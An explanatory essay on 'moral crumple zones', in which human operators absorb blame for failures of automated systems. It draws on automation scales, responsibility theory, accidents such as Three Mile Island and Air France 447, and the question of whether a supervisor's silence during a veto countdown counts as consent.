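# Moral crumple zones: blame and control when humans supervise automated systems

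## What a human supervisor of an automated system is asked to do

A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame for the failure of an automated system they had little control over. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) took the name from the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The human operator similarly protects the technology's reputation by taking the blame.

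The people in this position usually supervise an automated system, and their job is to notice when it goes wrong and step in. Pilots watch an autopilot, safety drivers sit at the wheel of a self-driving test car, and doctors check the output of diagnostic software. How much they can change by stepping in varies widely between workplaces, and so does the blame they get for failing to step in.

In a hypothetical case, a hospital runs a security program that monitors its network traffic. One night the program classifies the traffic from one server as the start of an attack. It notifies the analyst on shift that it will disconnect the server in 30 seconds unless she presses a button to stop it. The server carries laboratory results to the wards. Disconnecting it would keep a real attack from spreading through the hospital, but if the alarm is false, doctors would lose the results until someone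 reconnected the server.

### Four arrangements and a scale

The hospital could have set up the same program in other ways. Four arrangements cover most of the possibilities.

| Arrangement | What the program does | What the analyst does | Result if she does nothing | Level of automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The human acts | Shows the traffic, perhaps with suggestions | Disconnects the server herself | The server stays connected | 1 to 4 |
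| Approval rule | Proposes the disconnection and waits | Says yes or no | The server stays connected | 5 |
| Veto rule | Announces the disconnection and counts down | May say no before the countdown ends | The program disconnects the server | 6 |
| The human is only informed | Disconnects the server, then reports it | Reads the report, may reconnect later | The program disconnects the server | 7 to 9 |

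Human-factors researchers call the approval rule "management by consent" and the veto rule "management by exception". The veto window is the time between the announcement and the disconnection.

An analyst who is at her desk, well informed and quick gets the same result under approval and veto. If she is on the telephone or undecided, the approval rule leaves the server connected and lets any real attack continue, while the veto rule disconnects the server as if she had agreed. Speed is the usual reason for preferring the veto. In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) expected the faster pace of battle to make a human who must approve every use of force a handicap, and so expected armies to drop the requirement eventually.

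The levels in the last column come from a ten-level scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978, in a study of remotely operated undersea vehicles. Fully autonomous robots were out of reach for that work, so they described the steps in between. At level 1 the human does everything, and at level 10 the computer acts and ignores the human. Most later authors know the scale from a ten-line summary, but Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues went back to the original three-page table in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (2011). Its wording differs at level 6, which matters most here. In 1978 the computer at that level informed the human "in plenty of time to stop it". In the version Sheridan published in 1992, reprinted in Inagaki's *Adaptive Automation* (2003), the computer, still at level 6, "allows the human a restricted time to veto before automatic execution". Thirty seconds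 could fit either description, depending on what the analyst has to find out before she can sensibly object.

The scale is a poor guide to how much control anyone has. Its original title confined it to "a single elemental decisive step", whereas an analyst on a night shift faces a stream of alerts and has other work to do. The levels also don't form a strict ranking, because, as Johnson and colleagues point out, whoever gathers and filters the options may hold more power than whoever chooses among them. An analyst at level 5 who must approve every disconnection but sees only a one-line alert can do little except agree, while a colleague at level 6 who has the raw traffic and an hour to study it has real influence over the decision. Johnson and colleagues also noticed that level 6 implies a human who follows the machine closely enough to stop it, yet the scheme contains no stop function. Sheridan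 later remarked, with some surprise, that people had taken the levels "more seriously than were expected".

Time pressure also occurs at levels other than 6. When two airliners come too close, a collision-avoidance system calls out "climb, climb, climb", and the pilots should begin the manoeuvre within five seconds. Inagaki puts this system at level 4 because it cannot fly the manoeuvre itself and pilots may disregard the advice when they are sure it is wrong. He also gives an example that favours a higher level. In 1995 the crew of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, responded at once to a ground-proximity warning but forgot to retract the speed brake, and the aircraft crashed. A mechanism that retracted the brake without waiting for the crew's approval could have prevented the crash.

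Two common phrases describe the same division more loosely. A human *in the loop* must approve each action before the system takes it, as under the approval rule. A human *on the loop* watches a system that acts by itself and can intervene, as under the veto rule. People often use the first phrase to reassure. The University of Miami School of Law's *Madeleine Elish on 'Moral Crumple Zones'* describes a rhetoric in which a human in the loop guarantees that human judgment can always override automation, but the analyst has only thirty seconds to override the system.

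### What the analyst needs in order to intervene

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as a deliberate activity with two parts, monitoring and intervening. They judge its effectiveness by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. To monitor, the supervisor must have the right information available, notice it, and interpret it correctly. To intervene, she needs the authority, skill and willingness to act, and some useful action must be feasible in the circumstances.

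The analyst can fail at any of these points. The notice may name the server but include no sample of the traffic, or the sample may be on another screen. She may find the sample and misread it, because a nightly backup also moves many files at once. She may recognise the backup but lack permission to overrule the program, or hesitate because a colleague who overruled it last month let a real attack through. An analyst in that position is a nominal supervisor, formally in charge of a system she has little practical power to change. Gaube and colleagues warn of an "illusion of human control" where an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the agency to do it.

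They also distinguish layers of oversight. The analyst works in the real-time layer, where people stop or correct single outputs. In a systemic layer, developers and managers watch how the program performs over many cases, then retrain or redesign it. In a compliance layer, officers enforce regulations and contracts. People in those other layers decided how suspicious traffic must look to trigger the alarm, and they gave the analyst thirty seconds instead of five minutes. They made those choices without a countdown. Any estimate of the analyst's control has to compare it with theirs.

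### Four kinds of responsibility

Suppose the alarm was false, the analyst did not object, and a patient was harmed because a laboratory result was unavailable. Asking who was responsible could then mean at least four things. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes them, drawing on a scheme by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart.

*Causal responsibility* means having been a cause of the event. Porter and colleagues suggest a test from legal theory, under which a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the result. The false alarm, the running countdown and the analyst's silence were together enough to disconnect the server, and the first two would not have been enough without her silence. She was therefore a cause. By the same test, so were the developers who tuned the detector and the manager who chose the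 veto rule. The test shows who was a cause, but not whose contribution mattered most.

*Role-responsibility* consists of the tasks and duties that come with a position. The analyst's post makes her the last check before the program acts. Whether the hospital should have given her that duty is a separate question. By Porter and colleagues' criteria, a duty should be clear, suit the context, be achievable with the support available, and not conflict with the person's other duties. Their example of an unachievable duty is taking over an autonomous vehicle instantly.

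*Legal liability* is exposure to punishment or to a claim for compensation. A crime generally requires both prohibited conduct and a guilty state of mind. To prove negligence in common-law countries, a claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm falls within the scope of the duty. A program cannot be liable, because no legal system treats it as a person.

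*Moral responsibility* has two stages in this account, authorship and blame. A person is the author of an event if she was a cause of it and met two conditions that philosophers trace back to Aristotle. The control condition is that she could practically have chosen not to bring the event about. The knowledge condition is that she was not acting in ignorance and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. To deserve blame, she must also have fallen short of a moral duty or an expected standard of care. An analyst who could not see the traffic does not meet the knowledge condition, at least if she had no reasonable way to get that information. If her stop button did not work, she does not meet the control condition, however well she understood the situation.

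Causation and role are comparatively easy to establish after an accident. The analyst was on shift, checking the program was her job, and the log contains no objection. Neither causation nor role is enough to justify blame, but Porter and colleagues think that observers readily infer blame from them, because a failure to intervene is the most visible cause and a known person had the duty to intervene. This inference produces the moral crumple zone. Its legal counterpart is the liability sink, a person held liable as the last human in the chain, often because she is the easiest one to sue. Porter and colleagues allow that fault is often a matter of degree, and the operator may bear only part of it.

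### Too much blame and too little

Philosophers writing about automation first worried about a different problem, the responsibility gap, in which no human seems to meet the conditions of responsibility for a harm. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) argued that machines that learn while in use create such gaps because neither the maker nor the operator can predict what they will do. Sparrow extended the argument to autonomous weapons.

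Matthias started from the usual practice, in which the operator is responsible for what a machine does if it works as specified, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't. Responsibility passes to the operator with the operating manual, which lets the operator predict the machine's behavior and so control it. An operator with less control bears less responsibility, or none. If a technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars into a hole during a sandstorm, with radio signals taking twenty minutes to arrive, nobody would blame the technician, and society bears the loss. Matthias then supposed that the vehicle steers itself and learns from the terrain it has crossed. When it falls into a hole, the operator gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was sound and that the vehicle acted partly on data it had gathered after landing.

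Sparrow considered the case of a robot aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. He argued that neither the designers, the commanding officer nor the machine itself could justly be held responsible. Because he held that a just war requires someone who can answer for each death, he concluded that using such weapons would be unethical. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) applies this reasoning to present-day AI agents, arguing that neither the developer nor the user who prompted the agent can foresee what it will do, and that the law does not recognise the agent as a possible offender. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) contrasts fatalists such as Matthias, who think this gap in responsibility cannot be resolved, with deflationists, who think existing institutions can cope, and lists several constructive proposals between these positions.

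In a moral crumple zone, a person receives more blame than she deserves, while in a responsibility gap, nobody deserves the blame. An organisation can turn a gap into a crumple zone by naming someone as the system's supervisor. In a footnote about software that diagnoses cancer, Matthias described a "trivial solution" of having a human expert verify each diagnosis and assume responsibility for it. He dismissed the idea because the software was meant for places that had no expert. Many employers have since adopted a similar arrangement, with a human who may or may not be able to verify anything. Sparrow saw the danger in the military case. He allowed that one could insist on the officer's responsibility, but only by sometimes holding officers "entirely responsible for actions over which they had no control" (quoted in Danaher, 2017, *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*).

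Matthias's premise that responsibility shrinks with control suggests that we can tell an effective supervisor from a crumple zone by comparing the supervisor's control share with her blame share. The control share is how much of the outcome depended on her actions rather than on the machine or its designers. The blame share is how much of the moral, legal or professional blame fell on her. A blame share far above the control share marks a crumple zone, but it doesn't prove injustice, because knowledge and care also affect how much blame she deserves. An analyst who had gone to sleep in another room could do nothing about the countdown, but she would still deserve blame for leaving her post. For an analyst who stayed at her desk, the question is how much having thirty seconds and a button raises her control share, and how much it raises only her blame share.

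## Accident histories from which the idea came

Elish argues that automation spreads control of a machine among designers, managers, software and operators, while responsibility stays with the operator nearest the accident and the technology's reputation stays intact. Her main evidence comes from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. She first saw the pattern in the history of autopilots.

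### Autopilots and the pilot in command

Newspapers presented autopilots as a cure for human error almost from the start. Lawrence Sperry's autopilot first worked in flight in 1913, and three years later the New York Times announced in a headline that a similar invention "makes airships foolproof". In 1947 a US military aircraft flew from Newfoundland to England on instructions from punched cards, while the crew played cards and read books.

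Elish and Hwang (2015), in *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!*, looked at court cases from after autopilots became standard. They found that designers seldom took on more of the liability as autopilots did more of the flying. In *Klein v. United States* (1975), a small plane had crashed while trying to land in the wake of a large jet. The plaintiff blamed the air traffic controllers' instructions, but the court blamed the pilot for not switching on the autopilot, which would have corrected for the turbulence. In *Goldsmith v. Martin Marietta* (1962), an airliner had flown into a mountain. The plaintiff argued that the crew had unknowingly turned off the autopilot with an unguarded switch. The suit against the autopilot's manufacturer failed because the equipment manual warned of accidental operation.

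Under the US regulation 14 CFR 91.3, the pilot in command "is directly responsible for, and is the final authority as to," the operation of the aircraft. Elish and Hwang found that courts consistently upheld this rule. The pilot is responsible for the flight whether they use the autopilot, leave it off, use it wrongly or act on false information from it. Elish and Hwang called an operator in this position a "liability sponge", and the idea of the moral crumple zone developed from that phrase.

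The rule ties responsibility to formal authority. A pilot may overrule the autopilot at any moment and still be unable to tell when that is necessary, so the rule is less fair than it seems. The court record is also more mixed than the rule suggests. In most cases the airline, which chose the equipment and trained the crew, is liable for its pilot's conduct. In *Nelson v. American Airlines* (1968), an autopilot malfunction caused a violent manoeuvre that injured a passenger, and a California appeals court put the burden on the airline to prove that the cause was unknown and unpreventable. Manufacturers have occasionally lost too, when enough evidence survived to prove a defect. The cases support the claim that autopilot makers escape liability more strongly than the claim that individual pilots bear it.

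Accident investigators blamed pilots more directly. In 1934 both engines of a Lockheed Electra failed shortly after takeoff. The Bureau of Air Commerce, which then regulated US aviation, named the pilot's failure to try the right fuel tank as the probable cause. The Bureau also noted that supervisors had never established how much fuel the aircraft used, and that the fuel gauge had not worked properly.

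### Three Mile Island

The reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, heated water in one loop of pipes. That water passed its heat to a second loop, whose steam drove a turbine. If water stopped circulating in either loop, the core could overheat.

At 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, two maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the flow in the second loop. The automation responded as designed, shutting down the reactor and turbine and starting backup pumps within seconds. But valves that workers had left closed after a test two days earlier blocked the backup water. A relief valve opened correctly to release pressure, but then stuck and let the reactor's cooling water drain away.

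Alarms were going off all over the control room. The operators had no direct reading of how much cooling water remained and had to infer it from an auxiliary tank, which stayed full while the reactor lost water. They decided there was too much water and shut off emergency pumps that had started automatically. The reactor went without adequate cooling for more than sixteen hours, and over a third of its uranium core melted.

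Within two weeks the Los Angeles Times ran the front-page headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". An Associated Press story opened by saying that operators had turned a minor accident into a major one, and mentioned the poor design of control rooms only at the end. Staff of the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reached a similar conclusion that summer. Time's *Human error is to blame* quoted their finding that the plant's equipment and planned procedures "were adequate to have prevented the serious consequences" if the operators had let them work. The staff also said the operators had refused to believe instruments showing that the core was dangerously hot.

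The plant's owner, Metropolitan Edison, blamed the operators less than the regulator did. It was showing visitors a film that attributed the accident to "a complex combination of equipment failures, ambiguous instruments and operator failures". Time remarked that the film might now need editing, and that the NRC staff report would comfort the people who design and build reactors. The utility faced blame as the operators' employer, so it had reason to mention the instruments. An account centred on the operators suited the reactor's makers.

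The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, which reported in October 1979, found "a series of human, institutional, and mechanical failures". It counted inappropriate operator action as the major factor that made the accident serious, but it also examined why the operators had acted as they did and found that their training had not prepared them. Designers had concentrated on large pipe breaks, which leave operators little time to act, and had neglected small leaks that develop slowly. The control room was a compromise among several firms, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had paid it very little attention. The commission thought this division of responsibility had affected operator training even more. The NRC had no office that examined how people and machines worked together, and the commission noted that the agency kept licensing plants with control rooms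 as deficient as this one.

*Three Mile Island*, a report by the US Congress's audit office (GAO), compared eight investigations of the accident and found that most blamed a combination of equipment, training, design and procedures. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had known of many of these deficiencies for some time but had not considered most of them important.

Elish accepts most of this history and points out that the public remembered the human error. Even the President's Commission wrote in its opening pages that "except for human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident. Twenty years later, in a PBS documentary, the journalist Mike Gray said that the plant would have saved itself if the operators had left the pumps alone.

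### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The A330's computers relay the pilots' commands to the control surfaces. In the ordinary mode, called Normal Law, the computers override any command that would stall the aircraft. A stall occurs when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. If the computers lose essential data, they switch to Alternate Law, which lacks this protection.

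Over the ocean, ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The autopilot needed that measurement, so it disconnected, and the computers switched to Alternate Law. The three pilots were taking turns to rest, and the senior pilot was out of the cockpit. One alarm signalled the switch to the two junior pilots, and another signalled that the plane had left its planned altitude. One of them pulled back on the control stick, raising the nose, and a few seconds later a synthetic voice called out "stall". Pilots learn to recover from a stall by lowering the nose, but this pilot kept pulling back.

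The wings should have met the air at an angle of about 3 degrees, and a stall could be expected at about 10. The angle rose to 23 degrees. The other pilot pushed forward on the controls, but neither pilot could feel through them what the other was doing. A little over a minute after the switch to Alternate Law, the aircraft was still above 30,000 feet and could have recovered. By the time the angle reached 41 degrees, the computers were rejecting the measurement as invalid, and the stall warning stopped. Lowering the nose was the correct action, but it made the measurement valid again and restarted the warning, while raising the nose silenced it. The senior pilot had returned by then and could not resolve the problem either. The aircraft hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the tubes froze.

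In their final report, published in 2012, the French accident investigators concluded that the frozen tubes had started the chain of events and that the crew's responses had led to the crash. They included poor feedback from the aircraft's systems and insufficient training among the causes. American news coverage concentrated on the crew. CNN reported a "total loss of cognitive control of the situation" and mentioned only in the second half of its story that Airbus had known of the icing problem and begun replacing the tubes, though not yet on this aircraft. Elish contrasts this with a 1986 newspaper article about an earlier Airbus, the A320, in which an expert promised that its computers would protect passengers from "any dumb moves by the pilot".

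Since Elish wrote, the French courts have shifted the blame for the Air France 447 crash to Airbus and Air France. In 2023 a Paris court acquitted both companies of manslaughter. According to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026), the judges found some "imprudence" but no indisputable causal link to the accident. An appeals court reversed the acquittal on 21 May 2026. Airways' *Air France, Airbus Found Guilty in AF447 Crash* reported that the court held the companies "solely and entirely responsible". It fined each the maximum of €225,000 and called the crash a "foretold catastrophe" that they could have prevented by acting sooner on the icing and on pilot training. Both companies said they would appeal to France's highest court, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *France court finds Air France and Airbus guilty of corporate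 manslaughter*.

A criminal court has given the operators no share of the blame for Flight 447, one of the two accidents on which the concept rests. A verdict on two companies doesn't settle everyone's moral responsibility, and "solely" is hard to reconcile with a pilot who held the nose up through repeated stall warnings. But anyone who cites Flight 447 as a crumple zone now has to specify whose blame they mean and in which year.

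### Certifying the autopilot but not the handover

Elish attributes the focus on the pilots partly to how regulators certify autopilots. US rules require that a pilot be able to disconnect the autopilot quickly or overpower it. Under guidance that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued in 2011, if the autopilot malfunctions during climb, cruise or descent, the pilot must be able to wait three seconds after recognising the problem and still fly the aircraft safely. During manoeuvres and approach, the allowance is one second. Elish and Hwang knew of no studies that supported either figure.

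An autopilot counts as working correctly if it leaves the pilot the required time to respond to a malfunction. That time is measured from when the pilot recognises the malfunction, so the standard assumes that the pilot is monitoring successfully. It also doesn't address what a startled pilot will do once the time has passed. According to Elish, regulators certify the autopilot as software, but it works only together with the aircraft and crew, and no certificate covers the combination. When the autopilot on Flight 447 lost its data, it disconnected, as its designers intended. This did not count as a malfunction under the certification process, so by that standard the pilots were the only part of the system that could have failed.

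The details fit Flight 447 loosely because the FAA guidance she cites is for small aircraft, not airliners, but her general point still holds. Regulators and manufacturers treated automation as safer than people until something went wrong, and then expected a person to take over at the worst moment. Designers of a veto window can repeat this mistake if they check only that the supervisor gets the promised number of seconds. They can then report that oversight was in place, even if nobody could have understood the situation in that time.

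Elish saw the same arrangement moving from aircraft to cars. In 2015 Tesla proposed a small approval rule, under which the driver would click the turn signal to authorize each automated lane change. Elon Musk said drivers using the company's steering software could not yet "abdicate responsibility". Google's engineers instead decided that they could not reasonably solve the handover problem, and stopped pursuing a car that would need a human driver only in the hardest situations.

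### The Therac-25 and the conditions for a crumple zone

Some operators escape blame, as happened with the Therac-25, a computerised radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents in the mid-1980s. If a technician rapidly typed a certain incorrect series of commands, the machine delivered radiation while its display showed that it had not, and the technician would then repeat the dose. Investigators traced this to a software error, patients and families sued the manufacturer, and a 1986 New York Times headline included the words "Computer Mistake".

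Elish compares this case with her other two to work out when a crumple zone forms.

| Accident | How the machine performed | What the operators knew | Where the press put the blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therac-25 | It failed to do what its designers intended | Nothing, except that some patients felt pain | The computer |
| Three Mile Island | As designed, but with poor design and maintenance | That something was wrong, without the information or authority to correct it | The operators |
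| Air France 447 | As designed, after a mechanical failure | Enough to react, in principle | The pilots |

She adds that crumple zones tend to form right after a highly publicised accident. The Therac-25 overdoses, however, came to light slowly, and by the time the press reported them, months of inquiry had already pointed to the manufacturer.

Her own cases don't fully fit some of these conditions. A relief valve jammed at Three Mile Island, so the plant did not work entirely "as designed". The coverage of Flight 447 that she quotes dates from July 2012, three years after the crash and after a full investigation, so a long inquiry doesn't reliably protect the operator from blame. The single counterexample differs from the other cases in several ways, so nobody can tell which difference mattered.

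The condition about knowledge still seems the most useful. The Therac-25 technicians escaped blame because they plainly could not have known of the danger. The reactor operators and pilots had alarms and instruments, so people could later point to a reading they should have understood. If Elish is right about this, giving operators partial information puts them at risk of blame. A thirty-second notice and a stop button may only slightly improve a supervisor's chance of preventing harm, but she can no longer say that she could not have known.

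This is also part of why Elish considers the concept more than a new word for a scapegoat. Scapegoating usually needs someone to pick a person to blame. A moral crumple zone can form without anyone intending it, because the certification standard, the legal rule and the layout of the controls already treat the human as the only part that can fail. It also benefits the technology in particular, by making it look faultless.

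People can take the blame even when they are not supervising the automated system. Between 2015 and 2017, Google published accident records for its self-driving cars and attributed almost all the accidents to human drivers, yet a surprising number were rear-end collisions. Elish suggests that the cars may have been slower or more cautious than the drivers behind them expected. If she is right, those drivers took the blame for misunderstandings that Google's cars had helped cause.

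### How far the accidents support the argument

Elish chose cases in which she already saw the pattern, so they cannot show how common it is. An earlier version of her paper, summarised by the University of Miami School of Law, also drew on automated warfare, but she chose that case too. She set out to describe a mechanism, though, and a few clear cases can be enough for that. She also says that not every complex automated system produces a crumple zone. But she asks whether self-driving cars will create moral crumple zones and answers "Probably", a forecast that requires some idea of how often they occur. Her evidence about the press is also thin, because she quotes a handful of American headlines and stories and does not count how the coverage as a whole divided the blame.

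A harder objection is that the operators' mistakes were serious and mattered a great deal. If the operators at Three Mile Island had left the pumps running, the accident would probably have stayed minor. If the pilots of Flight 447 had lowered the nose in the first minute and kept it down, the aircraft could have recovered. By that measure, both crews had a large share of the control.

Elish doesn't dispute the mistakes, but she argues that other people had created the conditions for them. The plant's managers had known about the clogging for weeks and kept the reactor running, and they had workers test valves in a way that cut corners to save time and money. The two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours in highly automated Airbuses, monitoring systems more than flying. Earlier research had found that pilots' skills and awareness decline under those conditions.

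This reply is good, but it changes what "limited control" means. In both accidents the controls worked and the operators used them, but they didn't understand what was happening, so they mainly failed to meet the knowledge condition of responsibility. The distinction matters for a supervisor with a veto, because proving that her button worked does little to show that she was responsible if she had no way of telling when to press it.

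The official reports fit Elish's argument less well, because they named training, design and regulation among the causes. She can answer that the same reports also gave prominence to the operators' errors, and that news readers learned of those errors first. The 1999 documentary supports her, since the fuller explanation had been public for two decades by then. Even so, the headlines and the NRC staff's report concentrated the blame most. The President's Commission spread it more widely, and in France it finally fell on the companies. Of the two accidents, only Three Mile Island provides evidence that the operators' share of the blame lasted in popular memory.

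Elish also studies what people believed about fault, and she says that legal liability is outside her scope. She thinks these beliefs may reach the courts through media accounts and accident reports, and that people who think an accident was their own fault may never claim what they are legally entitled to. Both are plausible, but she doesn't trace a case from media coverage to judgment. In the case of Flight 447, headlines blamed the pilots in 2012, but a court still convicted the companies in 2026.

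Neither accident involved a veto window. On Flight 447, the automation disconnected and left the crew to fly. At Three Mile Island, the operators overrode automation that was doing the right thing, so their power to stop it made matters worse. Elish does not oppose automation and notes that it has made air travel much safer overall. Her cases are much more relevant to how people assign blame after a failure than to whether a supervisor with a deadline can prevent one.

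### Pushing decisions down to the operator

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to current AI in *Unsafe at any AUC*. Their title adapts *Unsafe at Any Speed*, Ralph Nader's 1965 attack on carmakers who blamed crashes on drivers. AUC is a common measure of a model's accuracy. They list mistakes that organisations keep making before disasters. One, "Kick the Can", is designing a system that leaves the difficult decisions to its operators or users, which lets the designers blame any bad outcome on misuse.

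Early factory owners and machine builders also blamed injuries on careless workers. Safety engineers eventually responded by designing better machines. Kroll and colleagues quote a 1915 principle that a machine should not proceed until the worker has performed any act that safety depends on. This resembles an approval rule more than a veto rule, because nothing happens until the person acts. But the principle suits a guard on a press better than a judgment about a diagnosis, since a machine can check whether someone pressed a button but not whether they thought about the decision.

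Kroll and colleagues include Flight 447, the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, and the 1986 Chernobyl reactor disaster in their list of crumple zones. The Chernobyl operators insisted that they had followed established procedures, and Kroll and colleagues report that the investigation found no specific component failure or departure from procedure. The accident arose from the way the parts interacted, after a delayed safety test was left to a late shift that did not recognise the danger. The operators still absorbed much of the blame. For AI, Kroll and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a chatbot that recommends a medicine the patient should not take, after which the hospital blames the nurse who failed to catch the error. This example illustrates the mechanism but is not evidence that it is common.

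They are more original on what such a nurse does the rest of the time. Software applies fixed rules, and professionals have to fit its output to each patient or client, often without the information they need to manage the risk. Kroll and colleagues call this "repair". An article in *AI Matters* (July 2026) makes the related argument that human supervisors do uncredited work that makes an automated system look reliable.

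Accident histories leave out the mistakes that supervisors catch, because those mistakes cause no accident to investigate. If a nurse corrects ninety-nine of a chatbot's errors and misses the hundredth, the hospital may conclude that the chatbot is dependable and the nurse is careless. Its managers may then give her more output to check and less time to check it, because her corrections made the chatbot look reliable.

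## Philosophical arguments on whether failing to veto is approval

An organisation can mistake a supervisor's silence for approval. Suppose a hospital's program disconnects a server because the analyst supervising the program did not press the veto button within thirty seconds. Her manager may then record that she approved the disconnection, which shifts some of the responsibility to her from the people who configured the program. That record is accurate only if her silence amounted to consent. If it didn't, she may still deserve blame for something else, such as not paying attention.

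### Silence as consent

Philosophers became interested in silent consent as a possible basis for the duty to obey the state. Few citizens have ever expressly agreed to obey, so John Locke argued that they agree tacitly by owning land in the state, lodging there or travelling on its roads. Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, rejected this argument because people can do all those things without meaning to consent. But he thought that genuine tacit consent was common outside politics. In his example, a company's chairman tells the board that next week's meeting will be on Tuesday instead of Thursday and that attendance is compulsory, then asks for objections. Nobody speaks. According to Simmons, the members have consented as fully as if they had shouted "aye", and they are now obliged to come on Tuesday.

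Silence has this meaning only under five conditions, which Simmons first published in a 1976 article:

1. It is clear that the situation calls for consent, and the person knows this.
2. She has a definite and reasonable period in which to object, and she knows how to do it.
3. She knows when that period ends.
4. Objecting is reasonably easy.
5. Objecting would not have extremely harmful consequences for her.

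If board members lack the knowledge or time, their silence may only mean that they misunderstood the procedure. Their silence may also mean that they were unable or afraid to speak because objecting was too hard or risky.

A countdown clearly meets the condition about the deadline, since the analyst can see exactly when her chance to object ends. A button makes objecting easy if it works and she doesn't have to find a password first. Simmons imagined a board whose members could dissent only by turning a perfect back handspring. A stop command three menus deep would be a milder obstacle of the same kind.

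Awareness is harder to establish. The analyst must have seen the notice and known that the program would proceed if she did nothing. If she was on the phone to a ward at the time, the log would look the same as if she had read the notice and agreed. The program could record whether she opened the notice, but people open notices without reading them.

A reasonable period for objecting depends on what the person has to find out. The board members need only a few seconds, because they already know whether they are free on Tuesday. The analyst has to open a sample of the traffic and compare it with the backup schedule. If that takes four minutes, thirty seconds is not a reasonable period, however clearly the program displays the countdown. The hospital could lengthen the window to five minutes, but it chose a veto rule because a real attack spreads quickly. That urgency justifies a short window,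 but a short window leaves the analyst too little time to check, which is a reason not to treat her silence as consent.

Simmons argues that silence can still be consent when objecting would have unpleasant consequences, but not when they would be severe. Board members who stay quiet because the chairman makes them nervous, or because he might not give them a lift to the station, have consented, but not if objecting would lead to dismissal and imprisonment. By this standard, an analyst who expects a sharp word from her manager consents by staying silent, but one who expects to lose her job probably doesn't. Simmons admits that the line is unclear. He also allows that some people would call coerced consent genuine but not binding, and he thinks the choice of words matters little because coerced consent creates no obligation either way.

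Even a window that met all five conditions would not quite turn silence into approval. Simmons defines consent as giving someone else a right to act where normally only the person consenting is free to act. Board members have that kind of control over their own Tuesdays, but the server belongs to the hospital, which gave the program permission to disconnect it when managers adopted the veto rule. The analyst's silence gives the program no new permission. She only declines to use her power to withdraw the permission it already has. Under an approval rule, the program has no permission until she says yes, so her yes is much closer to consent in Simmons's sense. The patients, who have the most to lose, have not consented under either rule.

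The analyst's manager might say that she must at least have agreed in her own mind. *A. John Simmons on tacit consent and political obligation*, a summary of the 1976 article, separates consent as an act from consent as an attitude of approval. A board member can consent to a Tuesday meeting he dislikes, perhaps because he is embarrassed to be the only objector. The analyst can think that the program is right without telling anyone. Simmons also separates consent from behaviour that merely suggests a person would consent if asked. An analyst who has let two hundred disconnections run would probably have approved the next one if asked, but that does not mean she consented to it.

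Simmons allows that the five conditions stop mattering if the person confirms that she meant her silence as a yes. The hospital could ask the analyst at the end of each shift which disconnections she had checked and agreed with, and which had simply gone ahead. It would then have a record of approval based on something she did.

### Silence in contracts and in diplomacy

Contract law usually prevents one person from deciding what another person's silence means. In *Felthouse v Bindley*, decided by the English Court of Common Pleas in 1862, Paul Felthouse wanted to buy a horse from his nephew John. The uncle thought the price was £30, and the nephew thought it was 30 guineas, or £31 10s. The uncle wrote offering to split the difference and added, "If I hear no more about him, I consider the horse mine". John did not reply, but he told Bindley, the auctioneer who was selling his farm stock,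 to keep the horse out of the sale. Bindley forgot and sold it, and the uncle sued him.

The uncle won at trial but lost before the full court, because he had not owned the horse on the day of the auction. Justice Willes held that he "had no right to impose" on his nephew John a sale that would go through unless John wrote to refuse. Willes accepted that John "in his own mind" intended his uncle to have the horse, but John had neither told his uncle so nor done anything to bind himself. An analyst who privately thinks the alarm is genuine is in John's position, and her manager is in the uncle's if he decided alone that her silence would count as approval.

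Open Textbooks for Hong Kong's *Exceptions* (2016) takes three exceptions from the Restatement, an influential summary of American contract law. Silence can bind a person who accepts services while knowing that the provider expects payment. It can also bind someone who means to accept an offer that requires no reply, a rule that might have bound John Felthouse. Finally, silence can be acceptance where earlier dealings make it reasonable to expect anyone who objects to say so. The Louisiana State Legislature's *Acceptance by silence* (1984), an article of the state's civil code, more broadly covers any "special circumstances" in which silence reasonably leads the other side to believe that a contract exists.

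The exception for earlier dealings comes closest to the analyst's situation. After months of night shifts, she knows that the program proceeds unless she objects. But the earlier disconnections are evidence of agreement only if she had time to check them; otherwise they show a long habit of letting the countdown run.

Diplomats use silence to bind whole states, and they generally regard this as fair. When the COVID-19 pandemic stopped the UN General Assembly from meeting normally, its *Decision 74/544* (2020) authorised its president to circulate drafts under a "silence procedure". States had at least 72 hours to respond, and a draft passed if no state objected. Under the Assembly's *Step-by-Step process for consideration of draft decisions/resolutions* (2020), the president's letter had to state the exact deadline and enclose the text, along with any available information about its cost.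 A state could object by emailing a letter. The president could then send the draft back for more consultation and put a revised version through another round. A state that let a draft pass could still publish a statement explaining its position.

States also used their power to object. In June 2020 the president proposed a way for the Assembly to vote while it could not meet, but the proposal failed because someone broke the silence, according to a letter to members from the UN General Assembly (2020).

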